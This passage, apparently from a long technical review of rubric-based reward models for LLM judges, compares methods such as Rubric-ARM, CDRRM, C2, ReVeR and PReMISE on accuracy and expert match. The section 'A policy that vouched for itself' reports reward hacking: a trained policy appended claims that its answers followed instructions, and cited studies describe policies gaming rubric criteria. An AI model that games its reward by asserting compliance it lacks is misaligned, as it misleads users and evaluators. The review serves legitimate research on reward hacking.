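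The full Rubric-ARM method averaged 74.8% on the ten tests, compared with 70.1% for Rubric-RM. Taking a majority vote over five judgements raised these averages to 76.2% and 73.0%. Rubric-ARM was also less sensitive to response order. Reversing the order changed its accuracy by an average of 1.3 points over six tests, compared with 2.5 for Rubric-RM and 22.1 for the most sensitive rival. Xu and colleagues attribute this to shuffling the responses during training.

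WritingPreferenceBench, a set of preferences between pieces of writing, tests the method on a new kind of task. Rubric-ARM was right on 63.2% of the pairs and Rubric-RM on 60.3%. The largest gain was in functional writing, from 58.3% to 67.8%, while scripts and role play didn't improve. The ability to write criteria therefore seems to carry over to some new tasks, although the judge was still wrong on more than a third of these pairs. All these results come from using the rubric writer with the judge it trained alongside, so they don't show how much its rubrics would help another judge.

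### CDRRM: comparing before writing

Most rubrics in the OpenRubrics data contain at least seven criteria. To test whether all of them mattered, Liu, Yan and colleagues randomly deleted one to three criteria from the rubrics in the training data and retrained the judge. Its accuracy on validation pairs fell by at most 0.42 points from 95.65%, so they concluded that many of the criteria were redundant.

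This is weak evidence. If one of seven criteria decides a comparison, deleting three at random still leaves that one in place about 57% of the time. A judge that is right on nearly 96% of the pairs may also barely need a rubric.

CDRRM tries to avoid surplus criteria by comparing the responses before writing the rubric. A large model, Qwen3-235B, first examines each response on the dimensions that matter for the prompt, such as accuracy or format. For every finding, it must cite the relevant requirement in the prompt and the passage in the response that meets or breaks it. It then compares the findings and writes the fewest rules that distinguish the responses. A smaller model learns to write such rubrics from 3,000 examples that passed a label filter like the one in OpenRubrics.

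The table shows the accuracy of an untrained Qwen3-8B judge. The one-step rubrics come from a writer trained the same way, but on rubrics that the large model wrote without the separate comparison. RMB is a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Rubric | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 74.7% | 74.9% | 76.4% |
| One-step | 86.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
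| CDRRM | 90.4% | 86.1% | 80.8% | 85.8% |

Comparing first added 6.8 points on average. Training the rubric writer on 12,000 examples instead of 1,000 raised the average only from 85.6% to 86.0%. Training the judge as well raised it to 87.0%.

Unlike the writers in Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, CDRRM's writer reads both responses at test time. In one example, a response to a request for a company summary breaks off mid-sentence, and the first rule in the rubric is that the summary must not be cut off. In another, the rubric for a geometry problem contains the correct answer, 1 + √2. The writer has already found the decisive fault or solved the problem, and the judge only has to confirm it. This may be a good way to compare two responses, but the rubric is specific to that pair, so it shows less about whether a model can tell in advance what a good answer needs.

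### C2: helpful and misleading rubrics

A rubric can also make a judge worse. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained two small models, Tulu3-8B and Qwen3-8B, to reason about a pair before choosing. They then gave each judge rubrics that its own base model had written. Across four benchmarks, average accuracy fell from 55.0% to 52.8% for Tulu3 but rose from 74.7% to 75.6% for Qwen3.

These small average changes combine large effects in both directions. Kawabata and Sugawara had GPT-5 rate rubrics for hard RM-Bench pairs and selected 300 pairs that each had at least one good and one bad rubric.

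| Rubric | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

The ratings are somewhat circular, since GPT-5 saw both responses and gave low scores to rubrics that favoured the worse one. Still, the judges clearly followed the rubrics, even when this led them to the wrong answer.

C2 uses both kinds of rubric for training. It measures how far a judge leans towards the preferred response:

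m = log P(preferred response) − log P(rejected response)

A positive m means the judge would choose correctly. A rubric is helpful if it makes m positive and higher than without a rubric, and misleading if it makes m negative and lower. Suppose a judge without a rubric gives the preferred response a 60% chance, so m is 0.41. A rubric that raises the chance to 80% is helpful (m = 1.39), and one that lowers it to 30% is misleading (m = −0.85). One that lowers it to 55% is neither, because m falls but stays positive.

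For each training pair, the base model writes 16 rubrics, and the program keeps the most helpful and the most misleading. The rubric writer learns to prefer the helpful one. The judge learns to label a rubric as helpful or misleading before giving a verdict. At test time, if the judge labels the rubric misleading, it gives a new verdict without a rubric.

This raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 58.3% for Tulu3 and from 74.7% to 78.5% for Qwen3. The ordinary Qwen3 judge reached about the same accuracy (78.4%) when it used rubrics from a model four times its size. Letting the judge reject rubrics helped more than training the rubric writer. On three of the benchmarks, Qwen3 averaged 83.5% with the full method, 82.0% with an untrained writer and 81.2% with a judge that couldn't reject rubrics. When Kawabata and Sugawara raised the share of bad rubrics from 10% to 90%, the ordinary judge's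 accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell only from 76% to 70%.

Training also changed the kind of mistake in the rubrics. The researchers checked 80 rubrics from the base Qwen3 model and 80 from the trained writer, without knowing which model had written them. The share that relied only on vague questions, such as whether the answer is accurate, fell from 34% to 5%. The share that required something beyond the prompt rose from 13% to 19%. Like CDRRM's writer, the trained writer is given both responses, and the rise may have come from learning to look for anything that separates them.

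CDRRM's gains are also smaller when measured against C2's baseline. In C2, Qwen3-8B scored 89.1% on RewardBench and 80.1% on RM-Bench with no extra training or rubric, only a prompt that asked for a detailed analysis first. CDRRM's scores with rubrics are about one point and six points higher, much smaller margins than those over its own baseline. The two teams may have run the benchmarks differently, but asking the judge for an analysis first may provide some of the benefit of a rubric.

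### What the label filter lets through

OpenRubrics and CDRRM both rely on the label filter for quality control. It removes rubrics that lead the judge to prefer the rejected response, including those that contradict the prompt or reward an irrelevant feature of the rejected response. If a label is wrong, though, the filter keeps rubrics that agree with it, as Auto-Rubric's check does.

The filter also keeps many rubrics that contribute nothing. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose correctly 65% of the time on the OpenRubrics benchmarks without a rubric, so a rubric it ignored would pass about as often on similar pairs. And because the filter tests the rubric as a whole, a rubric with one useful rule and nine useless ones can still pass.

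C2's training data shows that recovering a label is weak evidence that a rubric is good. Kawabata and Sugawara started with 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. For each pair, they sampled 16 rubrics, looking for one that led the model to the preferred response and one that led it to the rejected response, and sampled again if they didn't find both. In the end, 98% of the pairs for Tulu3 and 93% for Qwen3 had both. With enough attempts, a model can find a rubric to support almost any label. This is less of a problem for OpenRubrics than for Auto-Rubric because OpenRubrics makes only one attempt per pair.

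The filter can even make an accidental pattern look more reliable than it was. In the ten invented pairs, the longer response won eight times. If the model writes "covers the topic thoroughly" for every pair, and the judge applies this by choosing the longer response, the filter keeps the rubrics for those eight pairs and drops the other two. The criterion was right for 80% of the pairs, but the writer is trained only on the eight where it was right.

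A rubric-writing model that sees only the prompt can still pick up habits from the responses. During training, it learns which criteria usually go with which kinds of prompt, and another model chose those criteria after seeing which response had won. If longer explanations tended to win, the rubric-writing model will learn to include thoroughness as a criterion whenever a user wants something explained. Rewriting specific observations as general principles makes this habit harder to notice, because "lists five causes instead of two" becomes "provides comprehensive coverage".

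Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may still reflect biases in the models and datasets behind them, especially on subjective or cultural matters. Rubric-ARM's training could strengthen these biases, because the writer is rewarded whenever the judge predicts the label correctly, whatever the reason for the label. One way to measure them would be to train a second writer on pairs of equally long responses and compare the criteria the two writers produce for the same prompts.

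## RubricBench and ReVeR: learned rubrics against expert rubrics

OpenRubrics and Rubric-ARM keep or reward a rubric when it leads a judge to the labelled response, but a poor rubric can do this too. A more direct test is to compare the rubric with one that experts wrote for the same prompt. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides expert rubrics for 1,147 preference pairs. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) used them to compare trained rubric writers and found that a writer's rubrics can become less like the experts' while its preference accuracy barely changes.

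### Criteria written from the instruction alone

The pairs in RubricBench come from existing datasets, including HelpSteer3 and RewardBench 2, and cover general chat, coding, science, instruction-following and safety. The team kept only pairs that were difficult in at least one of three ways. A pair qualified if its instruction combined several requirements, some of them unstated. It also qualified if the rejected response looked better than the preferred one, for example because it was at least one and a half times as long, better formatted or more confident, or if judge models made two or more reasoning errors when they evaluated the pair.

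Nine practitioners and doctoral students with experience evaluating language models wrote the rubrics, so "expert" means something different here than in HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria. For each instruction, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the responses. A senior reviewer then merged their lists, kept only the criteria both annotators agreed on, and removed any that were subjective or inessential. Each rubric has between two and ten criteria, and most have four to six.

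The annotators could include requirements that the user hadn't stated if the task implied them. A walking tour for elderly people, for instance, needs places to rest.

### Judges with their own rubrics and with the experts'

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested each judge without a rubric, with a rubric it had written from the instruction, and with the experts' rubric. The table shows preference accuracy for six of the seven judges.

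| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Every judge did better with its own rubric than without one, usually by only a few points. The experts' rubrics added another 22 to 28 points. Two judges scored below 50% without a rubric, probably because the team deliberately selected pairs in which the worse response looks better. On ordinary pairs, the gap between generated and expert rubrics would probably be smaller.

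A test with human judges suggests that the main problem was the rubrics rather than how the models applied them. On a sample of 100 pairs, people were right 92% of the time with the experts' rubrics but 61% with Gemini's. Gemini scored 83% with the experts' rubrics and 54% with its own.

Generating more rubrics didn't help either. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four generated rubrics per prompt and 46.8% with 32. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two randomly chosen expert criteria.

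These results measure how well models write criteria unaided, not what they can learn from preference pairs. Two methods in the study are named after OpenRubrics and Auto-Rubric, but both just prompt a general model. The printed prompt for the OpenRubrics version contains the instruction but no preference data.

### What the generated rubrics got wrong

To measure expert match, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues had a language model compare each generated criterion with the experts' list. Two criteria match if they would accept and reject essentially the same responses. The comparison gives three figures:

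recall = expert criteria with a match / all expert criteria

precision = generated criteria with a match / all generated criteria

F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

F1 is high only if the rubric includes most of what the experts wrote and little else. Five prompting methods recovered 26–54% of the experts' criteria, and 54–76% of the criteria they generated had no match. The team calls this second figure the "hallucination rate", although an unmatched criterion may be sensible.

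Some generated rubrics were written as if an impossible request could be met. One user asked for Java code that would convert any SQL database query into a MongoDB query. The experts' rubric required the response to admit that covering every case is unrealistic and to state which cases it handled. The generated rubric treated full coverage as possible and required particular software libraries the user hadn't mentioned. It therefore favoured a partial converter presented as complete over a response that acknowledged its limits.

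Other generated rubrics did not account for information missing from the user's question. When a user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", the experts wanted the response to ask for the interest rate, but the generated rubric checked the arithmetic for whatever rate the response assumed.

The most serious errors concerned safety. One prompt asked for a detailed description of a real singer's headless body. The experts' rubric required a refusal, while the generated one required details of the neck. On the safety pairs, Gemini 3 Flash was right 25.3% of the time with rubrics from the OpenRubrics-style prompt and 91.3% with the experts' rubrics.

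Generated criteria were also more often strict about things that didn't matter. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated criteria for how rigid they were and how necessary to the user's request. It classed 13.7% of the generated criteria as rigid but unnecessary, compared with 8.4% of the experts' criteria.

Judges made mistakes with the experts' rubrics too. In one case, a judge noted that a response lacked the complete replacement code that the rubric required, then chose that response anyway because it explained the problem better.

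### Requirements that don't separate a pair

Liu and Wang, who also worked on OpenRubrics and Rubric-ARM, argue that their earlier approach has a built-in weakness they call response-induced bias. A model that compares two responses tends to pick out their differences and can miss a requirement that both meet or both fail.

Suppose a parent asks for a packed lunch for a school trip and mentions that the child can't eat nuts. Two responses suggest lunches without nuts, but both include food that has to stay in a fridge, which the child won't have on the trip. The parent prefers the first response because it offers more variety.

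| Possible criterion | Preferred response | Rejected response | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains no nuts | meets it | meets it | no |
| Keeps without a fridge | fails it | fails it | no |
| Offers variety | meets it | fails it | yes |

A rubric based on the contrast alone would ask only for variety. A new response with a varied lunch that included a walnut brownie would get full marks. The two more important criteria have a coverage of zero on this pair, so the label can't show that they matter.

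The rule about nuts would probably still appear in OpenRubrics, because Liu and colleagues also drew hard rules from the prompt itself. The fridge requirement is more likely to be missing, because the prompt only implies it.

### Writing the rubric before reading the answers

Liu and Wang's alternative, ReVeR, uses two four-billion-parameter models. The rubric writer receives only the prompt. It identifies what the user wants, which requirements are stated or implied, and how a response could fail while still looking relevant. It then generates hard rules and principles, as the OpenRubrics writer does. Its instructions are to keep a criterion only if several different good answers could meet it and it would still be useful for unseen responses.

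The second model judges each response alone. It can run a short Python program to count words or check for capital letters, instead of relying on its reading. Each hard rule scores 0 or 1, and each principle scores from 0 to 100. ReVeR combines them as follows:

score = number of hard rules met + (average principle score / 101)

The second term is always less than 1, so meeting one more hard rule outweighs any difference in principle scores. In one test prompt, a user wants a college recommendation in which the letter p appears at least 15 times. The better response contained 16 p's, met three of the four hard rules, and scored 10 on the only principle, for a total of 3 + 10/101, or 3.10. The other response contained 13 p's and scored 2.00. Rubric-ARM wrote the same rule about the letter p, but its judge has no counting program and preferred the response with 13.

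A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, produced the training examples. For each of 41,388 preference pairs, it wrote a rubric from the prompt and then judged the two responses separately. Liu and Wang kept the 30,310 pairs on which the preferred response scored higher and trained the small models to imitate the larger model's output. The preference labels determined which examples the small models learned from but did not affect how the larger model worded the rubrics.

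This selection could still introduce some bias towards criteria that separate responses. If a rubric for the packed lunch contained only the rules about nuts and the fridge, the responses would tie and the program would discard the example. But such ties made up only 5.2% of the pairs, so the effect is probably small.

### How closely the rubrics matched

Liu and Wang compared rubrics from four trained writers with the experts' rubrics for 419 chat prompts and 123 instruction-following prompts. The last row shows ReVeR after further training to improve preference accuracy. All figures are percentages.

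| Rubric writer | Chat: recall | Chat: precision | Chat: F1 | Instructions: recall | Instructions: precision | Instructions: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM | 28.9 | 20.3 | 22.8 | 43.8 | 26.4 | 32.2 |
| Rubric-ARM | 25.3 | 24.2 | 23.6 | 41.0 | 31.9 | 34.9 |
| ReVeR | 31.1 | 37.5 | 32.1 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 46.3 |
| ReVeR, trained for accuracy | 27.4 | 29.3 | 27.0 | 39.2 | 39.0 | 38.1 |

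ReVeR's rubrics came closest to the experts' on every measure, but the results only partly support the argument that contrastive rubrics overlook requirements. If omissions were the main problem, ReVeR's recall should have been much higher than Rubric-RM's, but it was only 2.2 points higher on chat and 3.4 points higher on instruction-following. Most of ReVeR's lead was in precision, meaning its rubrics contained fewer criteria that the experts hadn't written.

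The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of seeing responses. ReVeR uses a newer base model than the other two writers, learned from a different teacher, and is prompted to write the smallest sufficient set of criteria. A cleaner test would have the same teacher write rubrics with and without seeing the responses, then train a copy of the same small model on each set.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a method can use responses and still produce rubrics that agree with the experts'. Its method drafts rubrics using a strong model's responses, then drops criteria that a weaker model's responses clearly meet more often than the strong model's do. It also breaks the prompt into separate requirements and adds any that the rubric lacks. The resulting rubrics gave scores closer to those of expert rubrics than several competing methods did, including OpenRubrics.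 Response-induced bias may therefore come from relying too heavily on contrasts between responses, and a separate check against the prompt may be enough to correct it.

### Rewarding the writer for accuracy

Liu and Wang next trained ReVeR's rubric writer on 7,118 pairs from HelpSteer2, keeping the judge fixed. As in Rubric-ARM, the writer received a reward only when the judge chose correctly, so ties received none.

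On instruction-following prompts, F1 fell from 46.3 to 38.1, while preference accuracy rose from 61.0% to 62.1%. On chat prompts, F1 fell from 32.1 to 27.0 and preference accuracy fell from 52.7% to 52.3%.

Much of this is explained by the fact that ties earn no reward. Two responses often meet the same number of hard rules, so a rubric without principles gives them equal scores. A principle scored from 0 to 100 will nearly always separate them, and even if it favours one at random, it earns the reward half the time. The rubric writer can therefore earn more by adding principles, whether or not they are informative. The table shows the change on instruction-following prompts.

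| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rules as a share of all criteria | 66.1% | 52.5% |
| Pairs that end in a tie | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| Pairs decided by hard rules | 60.4% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on those pairs | 75.8% | 77.1% |
| Pairs decided by principles | 35.0% | 43.1% |
| Accuracy on those pairs | 43.4% | 46.5% |

When principles decided the outcome, the judge was right less than half the time. But the paper counts a tie as an error, so replacing ties with guesses raises the score even if most of the guesses are wrong. If a tie counted as half right, as a coin toss would be on average, accuracy would have fallen from 63.1% to 62.8% on instruction-following and from 54.5% to 52.8% on chat. By that measure, the training didn't help the judge recognise the better response on these prompts. Average accuracy over a wider set of eleven tests rose from 68.1% to 69.1%, and fewer ties may explain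 part of that gain too.

Many of the expert criteria that the rubrics no longer covered were plain requirements from the prompt, such as writing entirely in Spanish or putting exactly six asterisks before a summary. Criteria about generic qualities replaced them. On chat prompts, the share of criteria containing "accurately" rose from 1.9% to 7.2%, while the share containing "explicitly" fell from 4.8% to 1.6%.

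The packed lunch example suggests why a rule about Spanish might disappear. If both responses in a training pair are in the right language, the rule doesn't separate them, so it earns no reward. The writer never sees the responses, but its reward depends on how they differ, so training can reintroduce response-induced bias.

### A policy that vouched for itself

Liu and Wang also trained a chatbot model (the "policy"), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, separately with each of the four rubric systems. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that Rubric-ARM also uses. Here, GRPO makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

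They then tested the policies on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers to difficult user prompts, and on IFEval and MulDimIF, which check whether answers follow specific instructions. The policy trained on Rubric-ARM's reward improved on Arena-Hard but got worse on IFEval and MulDimIF.

| Test | Before training | After training on Rubric-ARM's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 52.9 | 62.0 |
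| Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | 53.1 | 55.6 |
| IFEval, strict check | 72.1 | 63.4 |
| MulDimIF | 51.7 | 39.3 |

Most of the gain on Arena-Hard disappeared after the adjustment for style. Training also made the policy more likely to end its answers with a summary or self-assessment. It did so in 133 of its 541 answers on IFEval, up from 10 before training, and 56 of these endings included an explicit claim that the answer followed the instructions, up from 1. A judge that only reads an answer may accept a closing claim that the text is within the word limit. ReVeR's judge can count the words, and the policies trained with ReVeR made at most two such claims.

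The added text seems to have caused many of the failures. IFEval has a looser check that allows for an extra first or last line and for bold type. On this check, the policy scored 75.4, slightly above its starting score of 74.5, so the main body of its answers apparently followed instructions about as well as before. An added closing note with normal capitalisation, for instance, would break a rule that the whole answer must be in capitals. On MulDimIF, the policy broke 63% of the capitalisation rules, compared with 4% before training.

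Rubric-ARM's reward doesn't always have this effect. Xu and colleagues used it with GRPO on the same starting model, and the strict IFEval score rose from 72.5 to 76.2. Liu and Wang trained each policy only once, so chance or their choice of training prompts may have contributed to their result. Rubric-RM's judge also compares two answers by reading them, but the policy trained on its reward claimed compliance only once on IFEval, so this way of judging can't be the whole cause.

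However, other researchers have seen similar behaviour. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy's answers increasingly included claims that they satisfied the rubric, even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing, and the judge sometimes gave these answers high scores. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced the effect by adding a bonus for self-praise in answers. The policy's score on IFBench, another test of instruction-following, fell from 31.7 to 23.7, while its Arena-Hard score stayed almost the same (10.3 and 10.5). Without the bonus, training raised the IFBench score to 33.3.

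A counting program prevents only some kinds of reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy that even strong judges scored higher than the original model on the listed criteria. Without a rubric, the same kind of judge preferred the original model's answers. A policy can meet every listed criterion while becoming less precise or more long-winded if the rubric doesn't mention precision or length.

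### Three measures that disagree

The four systems rank differently on expert match, preference accuracy and usefulness for training. In the table, expert match is the F1 on instruction-following prompts, and accuracy is the average over eleven sets of preference pairs. The last column gives the policy's average score after GRPO, which was 53.9 before training.

| System | Expert match | Preference accuracy | Trained policy |
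|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM | 32.2 | 63.9% | 55.1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 34.9 | 66.3% | 51.8 |
| ReVeR | 46.3 | 68.1% | 56.6 |
| ReVeR, trained for accuracy | 38.1 | 69.1% | 57.4 |

Rubric-ARM was more accurate than Rubric-RM but produced a much worse policy. Within ReVeR, training for accuracy reduced expert match without harming the policy. When Liu and Wang used direct preference optimization instead of GRPO, the order of the two ReVeR versions reversed, with the original at 57.9 and the accuracy-trained version at 57.4. With one run each, differences this small are weak evidence of which rubrics are better for training.

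ReVeR's lead over the other systems also comes partly from its judge's ability to count, not just from its rubrics. Counting helps the judge check whether a response followed instructions, and three of the four tests behind the policy average measure instruction-following. On RM-Bench's chat pairs, where counting rarely matters, ReVeR was right 65.9% of the time and Rubric-ARM 69.2%.

### Are the experts the right standard?

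RubricBench favours methods that, like its annotators, write rubrics from the instruction alone. ReVeR does this. A criterion based on a common fault in real responses might help a judge and still lower the rubric's precision score. ReVeR's prompt also includes worked examples based on RubricBench prompts. Liu and Wang left those prompts out of the test, but the examples may still have revealed what kind of criteria the benchmark contains.

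On the other hand, the experts' rubrics reflect more than the benchmark's conventions. The preference labels came from the older datasets, and the experts' rubrics helped both people and models recover those labels. On instruction-following prompts, the accuracy-trained version of ReVeR was right on 37% of pairs when its rubric matched none of the experts' criteria, and on 72% when it matched three. But on chat prompts, accuracy stayed between 45% and 58% regardless of how many criteria matched.

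A language model does the matching, which is another source of error. It agreed with human annotators on 79% of a sample of 200 criteria. One of Liu and Wang's examples shows how much its decisions can depend on wording. For the prompt "how to drink water", the experts wanted a clear step-by-step structure. The model matched this to a criterion that the answer be organised and "easy to follow", but not to one that it be clear and organised enough to follow without specialist knowledge. ReVeR produced the first criterion before the accuracy training and the second after it, so inconsistent matching may account for some of the fall in F1.

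Even perfect matching wouldn't show whether two rubrics lead to the same scores. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) compared ways of generating rubrics for financial research. One method, Qworld, named more of the experts' criteria than FinAutoRubric's own method did, but its scores agreed least with those from the experts' rubrics on all three benchmarks. Tkachenko and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring the same responses with both rubrics and comparing the rankings. A rubric then also gets credit if it produces the experts' ranking with different criteria.

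The experts may also be wrong or leave out things that users value. RubricBench's reviewers kept only criteria that the annotators agreed on, which probably removed matters of taste. In *DoGBench* (2026), a test of software documentation, generated rubrics tended to have more criteria than those written by the software's maintainers. Many of the extra criteria identified real improvements, although the maintainers might have considered them less important. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* that 10 of 48 expert rubrics gave more weight to the requirements that an expert panel judged less essential. *SoK* (2026), a review of how to grade legal answers, recommends treating an expert's rubric as a reference rather than the only right answer, and classifying each difference from it before counting it as an error.

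RubricBench contains questionable criteria. For the college recommendation, the experts' rubric forbids bullet points, although the user never mentions them. The rejected response happens to use bullet points and the preferred one doesn't. A rubric writer that follows the instruction would miss this criterion and lose recall.

The question about savings is harder to settle. The experts wanted the response to ask for the interest rate and not calculate anything from a guess. ReVeR's rubric also allowed a calculation with clearly stated assumptions. ReVeR chose the same response as the experts, but partly because the other one contained an arithmetic error. At 3% a year, $120,000 grows to about $291,000 in 30 years, not $337,000. Without the error, ReVeR might have chosen the response with the calculation. That would have counted as a mistake in preference accuracy, though a user who only wanted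 a rough figure might have found that response more helpful.

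## PReMISE: an audit of rubrics across four preference datasets

RubricBench can score a generated rubric because experts wrote one for each of its prompts. Nobody has written such a standard for general rubrics meant to cover thousands of prompts, so researchers need another way to evaluate them. In PReMISE, a framework from May 2026, Roy and colleagues at Amazon treat the rubric as a measuring instrument. A judge using a rubric can produce steady scores that have little to do with what people prefer, or sensible scores that a dishonest answer can easily inflate, so the team checked these properties separately, for its own rubrics and those of five other methods.

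### How PReMISE writes a rubric

PReMISE starts with 1,000 preference pairs from one dataset. For each pair, a model lists 5 to 15 criteria on which the responses differ and scores both responses on each, from 0 to 10. A program groups similar criteria, and a model merges those that measure the same thing. It may merge two criteria only if no response could score high on one and low on the other, so accuracy about biology stays separate from accuracy about databases. The cycle repeats up to ten times. On UltraFeedback, this reduced 3,151 candidate criteria to 711. Forty of those each combined at least ten original criteria, and the program picked about 20 of the 40, favouring criteria that were common and unlike one another.

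A criterion is common here if responses often differ on it, regardless of which response won. For instance, the responses in many pairs differ in length, but the longer one may win only half the time. Roy and colleagues therefore added a selection step, which keeps a criterion only if the preferred response scores higher on it often enough.

The rubrics from before this step contain some oddities. The UltraFeedback rubric requires exactly three bullet points under each category, a requirement that must come from a particular prompt. Under the HH-RLHF rubric, the judge should reward answers that accept the user's premise without challenge, and also answers that correct the user's misconceptions in the first sentence.

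### What the audit measures

PReMISE tested stability by having DeepSeek-V3 judge the same 500 pairs five times with each rubric. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which at least one run disagreed with the majority.

Three judges from different companies also scored the pairs, and the team measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

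Identical scores give 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

Applicability measures how often the criteria are relevant. A model decides this from the prompt alone, before seeing any response:

applicability = criteria relevant to the prompt / all criteria in the rubric, averaged over prompts

Applicability differs from coverage, which also depends on the responses. The prompts in all ten invented pairs are factual questions, so "more accurate" has an applicability of 1.0, but its coverage is 0.6.

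Specificity is a rubric's applicability on its source dataset minus its applicability on another dataset. A positive value means the criteria suit the source dataset better than the other one.

A long rubric may still measure only a few things if its criteria rise and fall together. Roy and colleagues estimate the number of independent dimensions from the variation in the criteria's scores:

effective dimensions = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

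Here pᵢ is the share of the total variation along the i-th independent direction. For two criteria whose scores vary equally, the result is 2 if the scores are unrelated, because each direction has half the variation, and 1 if they always move together. With a correlation of 0.8, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1 and the result is 1.38. Random scores would also look independent, so a high result doesn't show that the dimensions matter to anyone.

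The audit measures preference accuracy in two ways. In the first, a judge reads the whole rubric and picks a response, and the team compares its choices with the labels on up to 3,000 held-out pairs per dataset. In the second, DeepSeek-V3 scores both responses on every criterion, and a logistic regression, tested with five-fold cross-validation, predicts the label from the differences in scores. The second method gives a better idea of how much the criteria themselves contribute, because the judge can't simply pick an overall favourite.

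### Results on four datasets

The datasets were HH-RLHF, HelpSteer3, UltraFeedback and Arena-Expert-5K, a set of expert-level questions from Chatbot Arena. Roy and colleagues say their method works from human preferences, although UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4.

Four of the five rival methods extract criteria from preferences: Inverse Constitutional AI, Auto-Rubric, AutoRule and CritiQ. AutoRule draws rules from a model's reasoning about each choice, and researchers first built CritiQ to judge training data. The fifth method, AgentEval, uses only a description of the task. On every dataset it produced the same four headings: helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and relevance.

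In the table, applicability, specificity and dimensions are for UltraFeedback. The accuracy figures are averages over all four datasets.

| Rubric | Applicability | Specificity | Dimensions | Judge's accuracy | Cross-validated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 82% | −6 points | 3 of 4 | 68.2% | 66.6% |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 63% | −5 | 4 of 4 | 67.5% | 60.6% |
| CritiQ | 75% | +1 | 7 of 9 | 68.1% | 65.5% |
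| AutoRule | 40% | +4 | 18 of 25 | 68.2% | 65.8% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3% | +2 | 10 of 20 | 68.7% | 63.7% |
| PReMISE, before selection | 58% | +8 | 15 of 20 | 65.0% | 66.5% |
| PReMISE, after selection | 34% | +8 | 11 of 20 | 68.6% | 68.5% |

The cross-validated figures here give each dataset equal weight. The paper weights each dataset by the number of criteria the method produced on it, which puts CritiQ first with 69.5%. CritiQ produced only one criterion on HH-RLHF, its worst dataset, so its result there has little effect on that average.

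PReMISE's 58% applicability comes from its rubric before selection, and its 68.6% accuracy comes from the rubric after selection. Before selection, its criteria applied to more prompts, but judges using them were less accurate than with any rival rubric. Selection raised accuracy by 3.6 points but cut applicability to 34%.

Most of that gain came from UltraFeedback, where selection added about 10.5 points, averaged over the judges and prompt formats. It added only one or two points on each of the other datasets. Judges without a rubric were right on about 82.5% of the UltraFeedback pairs, compared with 71.4% with the unselected rubric and 81.9% with the selected one. Selection therefore mainly undid harm that the rubric had caused, possibly because the unselected rubric rewards simple structure and the removal of extra material, while GPT-4 tends to prefer long, formatted answers.

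The other accuracy figures also look less impressive next to the results without a rubric. The team tested three judges with two prompt formats each. In one of the six combinations, DeepSeek-V3 often did not answer in the required format when it had no rubric. Over the other five, judges without a rubric averaged 68.7%. Only Auto-Rubric matched this. These judges apparently predicted annotators' preferences well enough that a general rubric added nothing to their average accuracy. The clear gains that Xie and colleagues found came on benchmarks that mostly test correctness and safety.

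Criteria extracted from preferences had no clear advantage over AgentEval's four headings either. Judges using AgentEval were as accurate as those using AutoRule or CritiQ, and they agreed with one another more than judges using any other rubric did (α of 0.58).

Agreement depended more on the dataset than on the method. On HH-RLHF, alpha ranged from 0.61 to 0.81 across the six methods' rubrics, with PReMISE's measured before selection. On Arena-Expert-5K, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.39. Judges may find it easier to agree on whether an answer helps with a crime than on the quality of specialist advice.

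Roy and colleagues developed PReMISE and also ran the audit, so they chose both the measures and the methods to compare it with. They describe PReMISE as the only method with "non-trivial" applicability, specificity and dimensions, but they set no threshold for "non-trivial". AutoRule, with 40% applicability, +4 points of specificity and 18 dimensions, could reasonably qualify. The selected rubric gave the highest accuracy with two of the three judges, but its lead was at most 0.2 points, well within the margin of error. To their credit, they also report that no method won on every measure, and that with the smallest judge, Qwen3-32B, their selected rubric did worse than no rubric.

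### Why Auto-Rubric's figure is 3%

Xie and colleagues reported coverage of 72% to 98% for Auto-Rubric's criteria, while Roy and colleagues found that the criteria applied to 3% of prompts. The two teams measured different things on different rubrics.

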